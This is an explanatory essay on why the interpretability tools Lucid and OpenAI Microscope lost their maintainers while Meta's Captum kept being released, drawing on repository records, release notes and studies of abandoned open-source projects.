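Distill's page design seems to have spread via ICLR's blog post track. Under the track's 2026 instructions, *A more open process*, authors start from a sample file with "distill-example" in its name. Another blog post track, which explains its format in *Creating a Blog Post in Markdown*, based its template on ICLR's.

For interactive work, the hiatus statement recommended VISxAI, a workshop on explaining AI through visualization. The workshop began before the hiatus, first meeting on 22 October 2018 at a visualization conference in Berlin (IEEE VIS, *1st Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability*, 2018). It invites "explainables", pieces that use visualizations to show how an AI technique works. One of its organizers, Fred Hohman, was the first author of a Distill article on the design of interactive articles. IEEE VIS included a ninth edition in the programme for its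 2026 conference in Boston, with live demonstrations and discussions about the future of the format.

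## How Lucid and Microscope lost their maintainers, 2019–2026

Unlike Distill's editors, Lucid's developers and OpenAI don't seem to have published their reasons for stopping, so the evidence comes from release notes, repository records and comments on proposed changes. It suggests that regular work on Lucid and Microscope had mostly ended by the spring of 2021, more than a year before a change at Google broke Lucid's notebooks.

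### TensorFlow 2 and a one-line workaround

Google released TensorFlow 2 in September 2019, eighteen months after Lucid. In the original TensorFlow, a program first described the whole calculation as a graph and then opened a session to run it. TensorFlow 2 normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it, as PyTorch does. Lucid worked the old way, loading a trained network as a stored graph, attaching the image and the objective to it, and running everything in a session. According to a TensorFlow guide, code that enters graphs like this "should not be considered TF2-compatible".

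Converting Lucid would have been possible, since TensorFlow 2 still includes many of the old functions under the name tf.compat.v1. The developers instead showed users how to avoid the new version. "We're not currently supporting tensorflow 2!" is the notice near the top of the README, or introductory page, of *Lucid*. Colab used TensorFlow 2 by default, so users had to add one line to a notebook before loading anything else:

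```
%tensorflow_version 1.x
```

This was an instruction to Colab, which offered both versions. Lucid's notebooks would therefore run only as long as Google supported the old version of its framework in Colab. By then, several of Lucid's developers had left Google for OpenAI.

The README also warned that Lucid was research code and that its volunteer maintainers could not give much technical support. At least some of them were professional researchers who needed the library themselves. OpenAI said in its Microscope announcement that its team helped maintain Lucid, but Google controlled the repository, which belonged to TensorFlow's GitHub account. Lucid was "not an official Google product", and neither company had promised users anything.

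### A repair that waited a year

One GitHub pull request, a set of proposed edits that a maintainer can review and merge, shows how little upkeep Lucid was getting by then. In *Fixing notebook and adding jupyter*, Shulk97 offered to repair several notebooks from the articles on feature visualization and the building blocks of interpretability. Some still contained code for Python 2, an obsolete version of the language, and faults in Lucid's functions for saving and loading files had broken others. Shulk97 had also written versions with buttons and menus for people who wanted to study their own models on their own computers.

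Ludwig Schubert answered about a year later, "so sorry for ignoring it for so long!" Schubert was happy to merge everything but needed Shulk97 to reapply the edits to the current code. Shulk97 did so, and the automatic tests passed.

Then a second automatic check failed. Google requires everyone who contributes to its projects to sign a licence agreement, and the updated request included edits by other people, whose consent the check could not confirm. It didn't identify those edits. Schubert had run into the problem before, suspected a stray email address, and promised to look at it on Monday. The repairs were still unmerged when the conversation ended.

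This exchange probably took place around the beginning of 2021, because the updated request includes a version of a software package released in December 2020. Other small fixes from the same period did get into Lucid, including a spelling correction and the switch to TensorFlow 1 in Colab. Lucid still had users willing to fix it and a maintainer who wanted to accept their fixes. But Schubert had been one of the main contributors to Microscope at OpenAI, and was maintaining Lucid on the side, in a Google repository that involved Google's paperwork.

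### Departures from OpenAI and a change of subject

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, was leaving with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" to start a new project. The announcement doesn't name the colleagues. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, a participant reported that Chris Olah, who led the interpretability team, had announced on Twitter that he was leaving too. According to a later comment, about 90% of the people discussed there were at Anthropic.

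Microscope grew once more after this, when OpenAI added CLIP's neurons to accompany the article that Goh and colleagues published on 4 March 2021. OpenAI also created a small repository on 26 January 2021 with code for some of the article's diagrams. According to Ecosyste.ms, the last upload of changes to it was on 21 March 2021.

Work on Lucid seems to have largely stopped in the same month. A list of Python tools that Ecosyste.ms quotes gives 19 March 2021 for Lucid, apparently the date of its latest change when the list was compiled, and shows 42% of Lucid's issues as open. Smaller changes may have followed, but the last known addition to Microscope, the last change to the CLIP code and this date for Lucid all fall within three weeks.

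By the end of 2021, Olah's new team at Anthropic was publishing on language models. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes the question behind the work as how networks do things that nobody knows how to program directly, such as classifying images and translating text. The same question applied to language models, but the team had to give up Lucid to study them. Lucid makes a picture through hundreds or thousands of small adjustments to an image, and a word can't be adjusted by a small amount into a slightly different word. The researchers needed other ways to find out what a neuron in a language model responds to.

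People who stayed at OpenAI also moved on to other subjects. Nick Cammarata, who had contributed to Microscope, was still there in 2023, but by then he was working on explaining neurons in language models.

### Colab drops TensorFlow 1

The workaround in Lucid's notebooks stopped working after almost three years, when Google removed support for TensorFlow 1 from Colab. Google's *Release notes* for Colab list the removal under 11 August 2022.

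For a few months, users might still have been able to install TensorFlow 1 by hand. On 6 December 2022, Colab moved to Python 3.8, for which Google had never released a TensorFlow 1 package. Colab kept its previous setup available as a fallback until mid-December. After that, anyone who wanted to run a notebook linked from a Distill article would have had to rewrite the code or set up an older version of Python elsewhere.

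One user rewrote the code in a fork of *Lucid*, a copy that can be changed independently. The fork runs on TensorFlow 2, and its README gives Colab's decision as the reason and lists notebooks for all four of the main Distill articles. The fork is good evidence that the technical problem was solvable, but the articles link to the original repository, so readers would have to know about the fork to use it.

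The last push to that repository came on 6 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the index had marked it as archived by 16 January 2025. Someone with control of TensorFlow's GitHub account must therefore have archived it between those dates. On the later date, Lucid had 4,683 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, 656 forks and 85 open issues, a figure that on GitHub includes unmerged pull requests.

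### Microscope after 2021

OpenAI built Microscope for long-term comparison of networks. The Next Web's *Is this what machines see when they dream?* (2020) quotes OpenAI's promise on the site of "persistent, shared artifacts" for this purpose, but the last recorded addition is CLIP.

It is unclear whether the Microscope site still loads in late 2026. OpenAI's 2020 announcement contains no notice of closure, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said anything else about the site's future, but the site could have gone offline without the announcement being updated. Bozoukov cited Microscope in April 2025, but the citation doesn't show that the site was still running then.

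Some pages rely on Microscope to let readers check their claims. *clip enrichment circuits* examines units in CLIP that combine two signals, one from the unit's own layer and one that comes from an earlier layer and bypasses the unit's own. The page describes a unit in which the two signals represent sharply different concepts. Readers can click on any unit in a diagram to open it in Microscope and see the pictures behind such a claim. Without Microscope, they would still have the diagram and the explanation, but would have to produce the pictures themselves.

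### The attempt to move Lucid into Captum

Before Colab dropped TensorFlow 1, people from Lucid and Captum had tried to move Lucid's methods into Captum, which was backed by a team at Facebook. They planned to add the methods as a module called optim, short for optimization.

An early Captum README describes the module as a way to bring in "existing feature visualization code" from Lucid's authors. Another aim was to find out which parts of such tools were still awkward to write in PyTorch and suggest improvements to PyTorch's developers. The README's to-do list included giving Lucid's techniques the same interface as Captum's other methods and deciding whether to keep the functions for displaying images.

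According to a later README, Schubert came up with the original concept, and Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim developed it with help from Olah and Narine Kokhlikyan, first author of the Captum paper. Lim had also written Lucent, the best-known port of Lucid to PyTorch.

Besides drawing single neurons, the module stored images the way Lucid did and could measure how colours vary together in any set of photographs, not just ImageNet. Another part grouped activations with non-negative matrix factorization or arranged them with UMAP, steps needed for the displays in the building-blocks article and for activation atlases. The module also included a tool from the circuits research that estimated how strongly two neurons in non-neighbouring layers are connected.

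Work took place on a branch, a parallel version of Captum's code that its developers could merge into the main version when ready. In December 2021, *Optim-wip* (ProGamerGov, 2021) proposed changes to how the module combines objectives. ProGamerGov, a volunteer, was by then the module's most active contributor. Three and a half months later, on 5 April 2022, Captum reviewer aobo-y replied and questioned the design itself.

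The disagreement was about what a plus sign should do. Schubert had kept Lucid's way of adding two objectives together before running anything. In simplified form:

```
loss = DeepDream(layer_a) + LayerActivation(layer_b)
```

Here the plus sign joins two descriptions. The result includes a list of both layers, so the program knows which activations to record when it runs the network. The reviewer preferred an ordinary function:

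```
def loss(activations):
    return deepdream(activations) + layer_activation(activations)
```

In this version the network has already run, and the plus sign adds two numbers. PyTorch can do this without any help from Captum.

The reviewer pointed out that PyTorch supports more operations than the module did, and that users could not combine the module's objectives with PyTorch's existing ones. Much of the pull request added operations that PyTorch already had, such as absolute values, averages and sums, which partly proved the reviewer's point. ProGamerGov had also added a general function for wrapping any others a user might need.

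ProGamerGov answered that Schubert's design was easier to use. The program needs a list of the layers either way, so with the ordinary function users would have to name each layer twice. The design also made it easy to apply an objective to only one picture in a batch. Both arguments are reasonable, since the shorter form helps researchers try out combinations of neurons, while the reviewer's version leaves Captum's developers with less code to maintain.

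The timing was a bigger problem than the disagreement. The reviewer began by saying "I may miss some context/history here" and asked why the module needed a feature that had been part of its design from the start. ProGamerGov had to explain the intentions of Schubert, who took no part in the discussion. An earlier review had led the developers to replace Lucid-style functions with classes, so this was at least the second time someone at Captum had wanted a different structure. ProGamerGov ended the conversation by writing that the request could be skipped for now.

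ProGamerGov kept working on the module for another two months. Captum's *Pull requests*, in a copy from October 2023 or later, lists eleven requests for it that ProGamerGov made between 26 April and 4 June 2022. All eleven were still open. Seven add or update tutorials, and the others improve tests and documentation and add support for CLIP, including the version that Microscope had covered. On 5 June 2022, ProGamerGov created a separate repository for tutorials on the module. Ecosyste.ms' *captum-tutorials* dates the repository's last change to two weeks later and shows no stars.

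The module doesn't seem to have been included in any release of Captum. According to its README, documentation and tutorials would be on Captum's website, but Captum's *API Reference*, which lists the parts of the released library, has no section for the module. The list is recent enough to include tools for language models that Captum's developers added later. Nobody appears to have formally rejected the module. Its code stayed on its branch, where users could install it if they knew it was there.

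### Ports and rebuilt catalogues

Other people built replacements for parts of Lucid and Microscope. *Lucent* was the closest to Lucid. It reproduces Lucid's InceptionV1 example with nearly the same command, and its developers recreated the notebooks for style transfer, activation grids and reconstructing an image from its activations. They called it "pre-alpha", the stage before a first test version, and stressed that they were not affiliated with Lucid or OpenAI.

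Lucent was still useful in 2024, when Liv Gorton used it to draw the sparse-autoencoder features in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. Gorton also divided each feature's activation range, from zero to its highest value, into ten equal intervals and sampled photographs from each, because looking only at the photographs that activate a feature most can mislead.

Luna was inspired by Lucid but used TensorFlow 2 from the beginning. An undated description by its developers says it is under active development. Torch-dreams, a PyTorch library for research and art, received its last recorded change in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Xplique, a TensorFlow 2 toolbox that Thomas Fel helped develop, combines attribution methods and feature visualization in one library, as Captum would have done with the optim module.

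Lucid, Lucent and Luna all sent users with questions to a chat channel on Distill's Slack, so part of the user support for all three libraries depended on the community of a journal that is now on hiatus.

Microscope's replacements are smaller than the original. Akanksha Devkar's Hugging Face page lists an "Inception V1 Microscope" with 5,804 neurons. When the page was recorded in 2026, the tool was running and had been updated within the previous two weeks. It covers nearly the whole network, since InceptionV1's first three convolutional layers and nine modules have 5,808 channels in total, based on the sizes published by Szegedy and colleagues. Its dataset has about 63,800 rows, or eleven per neuron, which is consistent with one optimized image and ten photographs for each. The original Microscope had more techniques and covered seven or eight more networks, not counting CLIP.

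Youngjin Shin's browser, named *Feature Visualization* after the 2017 article, has pictures of over 1,500 units in InceptionV1 and lets visitors compare the article's objectives, such as a single neuron, a channel or a class probability. The *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has pictures made with Lucid and up to 100 photographs for each of 2,560 CLIP neurons. It is meant for a website called CLIP Microscope, but the instructions still contain "your-username" where the account name should be, and Hugging Face's preview of the data stops with an error.

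| Project | Built for | What it keeps of the original | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent | PyTorch | Lucid's commands and several notebooks | In use in 2024, latest release unclear |
| Fork of Lucid | TensorFlow 2 | The library and its notebooks | After August 2022 |
| Luna | TensorFlow 2 | The method, in new code | Undated |
| Torch-dreams | PyTorch | The method, in new code | May 2024 |
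| Optim module | PyTorch | Lucid's design, with tools for circuits and atlases | June 2022, apparently unreleased |
| Devkar's browser | InceptionV1 | Optimized images and photographs | 2026 |
| Shin's browser | InceptionV1 | Optimized images for several objectives | Undated |
| CLIP dataset | CLIP | Optimized images and photographs | Undated, preview broken |

None of these catalogues covers the combinations of neurons that sparse autoencoders find. Bozoukov, who studied such features in InceptionV1, called dashboards that show all of them at once an important next step. Reviving Microscope in its old form would not have provided such dashboards, because it organized its pages by neuron.

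### What ended the maintenance

Regular changes to Lucid seem to have ended about seventeen months before Colab dropped TensorFlow 1, so the move to TensorFlow 2 was probably not why work stopped. Captum's optim module stalled too, even though it ran on PyTorch. Microscope's pictures were already finished, so the change of framework did not prevent anyone from keeping it online. The change did mean that Lucid would eventually stop working on Colab unless someone updated it.

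The departures from OpenAI fit the dates much better. Olah's became known around the end of 2020, when the CLIP article was already under way, and activity dropped off soon after the article appeared. But the departures don't explain why maintenance was already slipping while the team was together, when Schubert neglected Shulk97's pull request for about a year. The forum discussion of the departures also names only Olah among the six people credited with Microscope, so the other five could in principle have carried on.

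A change of research topic is probably the main reason that Lucid and Microscope lost their maintainers, with departures from OpenAI making it harder for anyone else to take over. Olah, Carter and Schubert had all worked on Lucid or its articles at Google before they went to OpenAI. The OpenAI team kept helping to maintain Lucid because they still studied vision networks and needed the library every day. When Olah left OpenAI, the research topic changed too, and the maintenance did not continue. Cammarata also stopped working on vision, although he stayed at OpenAI. This conclusion rests on a handful of careers, and a statement from Schubert or Petrov could change it.

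Doubts about feature visualization are the weakest explanation for why Lucid and Microscope lost their maintainers. Most of the critical experiments came too late to be a cause, and researchers who took them seriously often tried to improve the pictures. *VITAL* (2025), for example, cites one of the experiments with volunteers and proposes a way to make feature visualizations easier to understand.

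People outside the original team still wanted what Lucid and Microscope had offered. They could copy the code and regenerate the neuron images, but they couldn't merge a fix into TensorFlow's repository or change where OpenAI's web addresses led. Only Google and OpenAI could give them that access, and there is no sign that either company offered it.

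## Why Captum is still released, 2021–2026

Unlike Lucid, Captum still has maintainers who can merge fixes and publish new versions. Developers at Meta (called Facebook until October 2021) have released six more versions since 0.4 in July 2021, the latest in April 2026. The table leaves out 0.4.1, which mainly added tutorials. The release dates come from piwheels. The changes come from release notes on Ecosyste.ms, except those for 0.9, which come from the project's page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages.

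| Version | Released | Months since previous release | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 March 2022 | 4 | Traces predictions to training examples |
| 0.6 | 27 December 2022 | 10 | Gates that learn which inputs a model can do without |
| 0.7 | 5 December 2023 | 11 | Attribution for language models |
| 0.8 | 27 March 2025 | 16 | Influence functions, more language-model methods |
| 0.9 | 17 April 2026 | 13 | No more Captum Insights, newer Python and PyTorch required |

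### Tracing predictions to training examples

Suppose a network labels a husky "wolf" because someone mislabeled several huskies in its training set. A heat map can't reveal this, since it covers only the photograph being classified. Captum 0.5 added TracInCP, a method for searching for the training examples responsible.

TracInCP needs copies of the network's weights that the developer saved at several points during training. For each copy, it calculates how a small change in every weight would affect the network's error, first on a training example and then on the photograph being studied. If these two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the first picture also reduced the error on the second. The score adds this up:

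influence = Σ over saved copies of step size × (training gradient · test gradient)

If the user enters "wolf" as the label for the husky photograph, the mislabelled huskies should get high scores. Scoring a whole training set takes time proportional to its size. A faster variant uses only the gradients in the last layer.

Unlike most of Captum, the gates in version 0.6 have to be in place before training. Each gate can shut off one input, and training penalizes open gates, so the gates that stay open show which inputs the model needs.

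Version 0.8 added influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test example would change if a training example counted slightly less. They require only one saved copy of the weights:

influence = test gradient × H⁻¹ × training gradient

H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the error curves as the weights change. For a model with a single weight, gradients of 3 and 2 and a curvature of 4 give 3 × 2 / 4 = 1.5. If the curvature were 0.04, the result would be 150, because the weight can change a lot where the error is almost flat.

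For InceptionV1's 6.8 million weights, H would have about 46 trillion entries. Captum has a slow version for small models that builds all of H, and a faster one that finds the directions of greatest curvature without building it. Both keep only those directions, perhaps 50 of them. This avoids dividing by numbers close to zero but also discards the flat directions, where the formula could give the largest effects.

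### Attribution for language models

A language model continues a text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a probability for every possible next token. Attribution is easier to adapt to text than Lucid's method because a program can replace parts of an existing text and run the model again.

Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe how version 0.7 does this:

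1. The user divides the prompt into features, which can be tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences.
2. The user chooses a baseline for each feature, such as another city in place of a city.
3. Captum fixes a response, either one the user supplies or the one the model is most likely to give.
4. Captum replaces features with their baselines and measures how the log-probability of that response changes.

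The response has to stay fixed because the model might otherwise answer the changed prompt with a different text, leaving nothing to compare. Its log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

log P(response) = Σ log P(token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens)

In an example with invented numbers, the prompt is "Ana lives in Oslo and is a mountain guide. On Sundays Ana likes", and the response is "skiing". If the model gives "ski" a probability of 0.5 and then "ing" a probability of 0.8, the response has a probability of 0.40. The logarithms of the two token probabilities, −0.693 and −0.223, add up to −0.916. The baselines are "Lisbon" for the city and "teacher" for the job.

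| City | Job | Probability of "skiing" (invented) | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | mountain guide | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| Lisbon | mountain guide | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Oslo | teacher | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Lisbon | teacher | 0.02 | −3.91 |

Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time. Replacing Oslo divides the probability by 4, so the city scores log 4, or 1.39. Replacing the job halves it, for a score of 0.69. These scores add up to 2.08, but replacing both features lowers the log-probability by 3.00. Ablation underestimates their combined effect here because either fact alone is a reason to expect skiing. Shapley values average each feature's effect over both orders of adding the features. They give the city 1.84 and the job 1.15, which add up to the whole change apart from rounding.

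Exact Shapley values are affordable for a short prompt, since five features have only 32 combinations of original and baseline.

Because logarithms measure ratios, a fall from 0.0004 to 0.0001 would also score 1.39, although the model would almost never give that response. The score also depends on the baseline. If the user had replaced Oslo with Bergen, another Norwegian city, Oslo might have scored close to zero.

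Miglani and colleagues recommend baselines that keep the text natural. Replacing only "Palm" in "Palm Coast" could produce the name of a city that doesn't exist, and the model's response might reveal little about how it handles the original text. Users can also group features, such as a city and its state, so that Captum replaces them together.

In the paper's main example, the prompt is "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include", and the response is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The baselines include other cities, states and jobs, and a woman's name with "Her". "Palm Coast" had the highest Shapley value for golf, 1.08, meaning it made golf about three times as likely on average. "Lawyer" scored 0.76. "Dave" and "His" raised the log-probability of golf by 0.47 and 0.22 and lowered that of cooking by 0.45 and 0.26, an association that Miglani and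 colleagues call potentially biased.

The example doesn't fully follow the paper's advice. It scores the city and the state separately, so some variants of the prompt must have placed Palm Coast in Washington or Massachusetts, and others paired "Dave" with "Her". The example also uses only one original prompt, so it demonstrates the tool but doesn't establish how the model treats men and women.

Replacing words in a prompt directly shows what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bilodeau's group had recommended this kind of test after proving that integrated gradients can't guarantee such answers. Captum also applies integrated gradients to language models, using the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. These numbers can change gradually, but the intermediate values generally don't correspond to any word.

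### The end of Insights and the official Conda package

Captum Insights, the visual tool for browsing attributions, lasted until version 0.8, whose release notes announced its end without giving a reason. Insights took a lot of work to maintain for its size, since it needed a web server and a JavaScript interface while the rest of Captum is a Python library.

According to an issue on GitHub, the developers deleted Insights from the code in February 2026. As a result, "Model Understanding with Captum", a beginners' tutorial on PyTorch's website, crashed with version 0.9 when loading Insights. On 5 May 2026, payal101 proposed cutting that part of the tutorial (*Revise Captum setup and remove visualization code*). Another user, gtsitsik, proposed telling readers to install the older version instead (*Update Captum tutorial dependencies for Captum 0.8.0*). Both proposals were open when last recorded.

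The tutorial had been out of date for years. It still listed Python 3.6, which lost support in December 2021, and an old version of a plotting package to avoid a bug that Captum had since fixed. One of its image-display commands already failed in Captum 0.8. Captum, like Lucid, has outdated teaching material, but the problem is much milder because readers can get the tutorial mostly working by installing 0.8.

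Captum also lost its official package for Conda, a program that many scientists use to install software. In late 2024, PyTorch decided to stop publishing Conda packages because they took too much work for the number of downloads. Captum's last release on PyTorch's Conda channel was 0.8. By January 2026, version 0.6 had 226,214 downloads on that channel, but version 0.7 had only 38,426, according to Anaconda, the company behind Conda.

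Conda users can still get Captum from other channels. The volunteers who run conda-forge skipped version 0.8 but added 0.9 soon after its release, and Anaconda's own channel had it by 20 May 2026.

### Users and contributors

The download figures below come from Cloudsmith, which tracks software packages, and the others from Ecosyste.ms.

| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads per week | 59,740 | December 2025 |
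| Projects that depend on Captum | 65 | December 2025 |
| Contributors to the code | 127 | About May 2025 |
| Contributors with academic addresses | 5 | About May 2025 |
| Pull requests in the past year | 420 | About September 2025 |
| Open issues, including unmerged pull requests | 265 | April 2026 |
| Stars on GitHub | 5,388 | April 2026 |

Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems often reinstall a package every time they test a program. The 420 pull requests also make development look faster than it was, because dozens of the changes in version 0.8 only improved type annotations, which are notes in the code about what kind of data each function expects.

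A few people do most of the work on Captum. Vivek Miglani, the most active contributor, made nearly 30% of all changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *github.com/pytorch/captum*. Of the 30 most active accounts, 26 appear to have Facebook or Meta email addresses, although the index hides most of the letters. ProGamerGov, the volunteer who worked on moving Lucid's methods into Captum, is one of the other four.

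### A paid team

The contributor list is the best evidence that Captum is still released because Meta employs its maintainers. The release notes also show that new people have taken over publishing the releases, whereas nobody took over Lucid in this way. Orion Reblitz-Richardson published Captum's first release, Miglani the next four, Aobo Yang the four after that, and Zach Carmichael version 0.8.

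In early 2025, a user reported an error on GitHub after following a Captum tutorial that relied on code newer than the latest release. Sarah Tran dealt with the report while "oncall", which suggests that the developers took turns answering users. Tran acknowledged that the last release was over a year old and said that the team was trying to get a new one out. Version 0.8 followed about six weeks after Tran's fix. In the year to about September 2025, Captum issues took 24 days to close on average, not counting those still open, whereas Shulk97 had waited about a year for a first reply from Lucid.

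Captum seems to be part of several people's jobs at Meta. In a list from December 2025, many of its pull requests have the labels "fb-exported" and "meta-exported", so developers probably write these changes in Meta's internal code first and then copy them to GitHub. Google and OpenAI employed Lucid's developers too, but those developers maintained Lucid as volunteers.

### PyTorch, language models and users outside research

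Captum also benefits from the success of PyTorch, the framework it is built on. PyTorch 2.9 contained 3,216 changes from 452 contributors since the previous version, so it is unlikely to be abandoned soon. Captum's developers still have to keep up with it. In version 0.5, for example, they switched to a new PyTorch function for reading gradients, and in 0.8 they fixed integrated gradients for Apple's graphics processors. PyTorch's success made this upkeep worthwhile, but it didn't save the module based on Lucid.

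That module and the language-model tools used the same framework and had the same company behind them. The module produced images for vision networks, and its most active developer was a volunteer. Meta's staff wrote the language-model tools, which suited what researchers and companies were working on by 2023. Captum may therefore have lasted because its methods could be applied to language models as research shifted to them, or because paid staff were there to adapt them. The comparison supports both explanations but can't separate them.

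Before version 0.7, other developers had built two libraries for explaining language models, Ecco and Inseq, on Captum's attribution methods, which also suggests that the methods were easy to adapt. They could reuse these methods because attribution needs only an input and an output, whether the input is a photograph or a sentence.

Captum has users outside research, but their effect on its survival is harder to demonstrate. The French government's *Package Usage* index on code.gouv.fr lists two public-sector projects that use it, one for the health ministry and the other a text classifier from Insee, the national statistics institute. A 2020 talk showed how to use Captum with Fiddler, a commercial product for monitoring models. Such users give Meta a reason to keep the library working, but they seem to have contributed little code. Popularity alone can't explain Captum's survival either,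 since Lucid had almost as many stars on GitHub.

Meta may keep releasing Captum more for its own needs than for outside users. The company's internal copy of the code suggests that it still uses the library, but it hasn't published how much.

### Slower releases and dependence on Meta

Captum had seven releases in the 29 months from October 2019 to March 2022, but only four in the next 49 months. During long gaps, users may read about features on the website that the released package doesn't have, as in the case Tran handled. Activity may also be falling. SourcePulse's *captum by pytorch* counted eight pull requests in 30 days in early 2026, compared with an average of 35 a month in the year to September 2025, although one quiet month could be chance.

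Other parts of the project get little attention. In September 2026, Captum's *Overview* still had "TODO: Add content here" in place of an explanation of how the library's components work together. In the Captum section of PyTorch's forum, only one discussion had a new post between early February 2025 and mid-July 2026. Users may be asking their questions on GitHub instead, where they opened 34 issues in a year.

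Captum's dependence on Meta is a bigger risk than its slow releases. By December 2025, its repository had moved from PyTorch's GitHub account to one called meta-pytorch. If Meta gave the maintainers other work, outsiders could continue developing a copy, but they would need Meta's permission to publish new versions under Captum's name on PyPI.

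## What keeps shared research software maintained

Lucid's developers don't seem to have explained why they stopped, but the developers of many other abandoned projects have. Coelho and Valente (2017), in *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail*, started from the 5,000 GitHub projects with the most stars in September 2016. They found 542 that had gone a year without changes and 76 whose README said nobody maintained them. They emailed 414 developers and received 118 replies, and they found explanations for another 36 projects in the README.

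The two researchers mainly asked developers why they had stopped. They avoided asking about "failure", because someone might abandon a project and still consider it a success. They sorted the answers into themes separately, then met to settle their differences. They counted a project as failed if its developers had stopped with no plan to resume or had declared it dead in the README, unless the developers considered it finished. This left 104 projects, six of which had more than one reason for stopping.

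| Reason for stopping | Projects |
|---|---|
| A competitor took its place | 27 |
| People no longer needed what it did | 20 |
| The main developer lacked time | 18 |
| The main developer lost interest | 18 |
| It relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| The developers fell out | 3 |
| Legal problems | 2 |
| A company bought it | 1 |

The "lost interest" category includes developers who changed jobs, moved to another subject or were fired. Most of the projects were libraries, many for websites and phones. Google or Apple was the competitor in 12 of the 27 cases of competition, and research tools probably face less competition of this kind. The developers reported the reasons themselves, and fewer than a third of those asked replied.

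### Where the four cases fit

| Case | Closest reason in the survey | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distill | Lack of time | Strong, from the editors' own statement, although Distill was a journal |
| Lucid | Loss of interest, then outdated technology | Thin, from dates and repository records |
| Microscope | Loss of interest | Very thin, with no statement and no certainty that the site is down |
| Captum | None, since Meta still releases it | Good on who does the work, thin on why Meta pays for it |

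The survey's most common reason, replacement by a competitor, fits none of the four. Lucent and Luna copied Lucid's method, but neither replaced it. "Loss of interest" is also a harsh description of what happened to Lucid, whose developers had moved on to language models and no longer needed it.

Lucid also casts doubt on one of the survey's rules. Coelho and Valente did not accept a respondent's lack of time or interest as a reason if the project belonged to an organization and the respondent had made less than half of the changes. They assumed that colleagues could take over. Lucid belonged to TensorFlow's GitHub account, but no colleague took over. The rule removed only four projects, so it hardly affects the totals.

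### How long research code lasts

In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026), Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues followed 28 tools that test how well models perform on altered or hostile inputs. On 21 January 2026, only five had received a change in the previous 180 days, 22 had not, and the owner had archived the remaining one. The researchers estimate that half of such tools become inactive within 3.39 years of their first change, although the paper gives 2.89 years elsewhere. Lucid was typical by this standard, with about three years between its release and its last recorded change.

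Scientific software in general seems to last longer. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, used language models to find 18,247 scientific projects and sort them by purpose. They treated six months without changes as abandonment and calculated the average lifetime within a 15-year window:

| Type of project | Average lifetime |
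|---|---|
| Code for a particular publication | 3.94 years |
| Tools for one scientific field | 6.52 years |
| Infrastructure for many fields | 7.44 years |
| All projects | 6.44 years |

These averages are higher partly because the study included only projects with more than 300 changes, at least three authors and over six consecutive months of activity. Both studies also count a finished tool that needs no changes as abandoned.

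Popularity is a poor guide to whether anyone still maintains a tool. CleverHans, a library for attacking image classifiers, had over 6,400 stars, the most of the 28 robustness tools, but was inactive. In *SemRepo*, Rafay, Susanti and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 repositories linked to scientific papers and found almost no correlation (0.08) between a repository's stars and the share of its reported problems that had been closed.

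### Three later interpretability tools

Neuronpedia is the closest thing to a Microscope for language models. Johnny Lin started it in the summer of 2023, working full time and paying for the servers out of personal savings. It began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and soon became a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 to build tools for researchers.

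By March 2025, Neuronpedia covered 11 models and more than 60 million features, many of them combinations of neurons. It had adapted as research moved beyond single neurons, which Microscope, with its pages for single neurons, never did. Lin then published the code, after pausing most other major changes for two months to prepare it. One reason was that every collaboration with researchers had depended on Neuronpedia's own engineers, and publishing the code let researchers write their parts themselves. Lin thanks three grant-making funds and OpenAI's Superalignment team for their contributions.

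TransformerLens is a library for reading and changing the activations of language models. According to its README, Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding the public tools poor. Its interface drew on Garcon, a tool Chris Olah and Nelson Elhage built at Anthropic. In spring 2024, Joseph Bloom, another of its developers, asked the software engineer Bryce Meyer to become the main maintainer. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reports merging about 30 pull requests in the first month of part-time work, many of which had waited a long time. Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, took over in February 2026 when Meyer needed to step back.

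nnsight is another library for examining and changing a model's activations. It can send an experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University that runs large models on shared computers. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, so researchers can study models that would not fit on their own machines.

| | Neuronpedia | nnsight and NDIF | TransformerLens |
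|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Lin at first, later grants | US National Science Foundation | No funder named |
| Who may change the code | Anyone in a copy, Neuronpedia's team in the original | Anyone in a copy, the project's team in the original | Anyone in a copy, the maintainers in the original |
| If the founder leaves | Untested, but others could run the public code and data | Untested, and the service also needs continued funding | The library has already had two new main maintainers |
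| State in 2026 | New tools in April and a blog post in May | Joint work with Neuronpedia in January | Version 3.0 in April |

The table's last row comes from the projects' own announcements, except the nnsight entry, which comes from Neuronpedia's blog. The row shows that the projects were active but not how secure their funding is.

### Paying people to maintain the code

Captum is the strongest case for paying maintainers, since Meta employs most of them. But a company's involvement doesn't guarantee upkeep. Among the robustness tools that Owotogbe and colleagues studied, only two of the seven from companies were still active, compared with three of the 20 from academia. One of the two active company tools was the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which has had 109 contributors. IBM handed it to a branch of the Linux Foundation in 2020, so it no longer depended on IBM alone.

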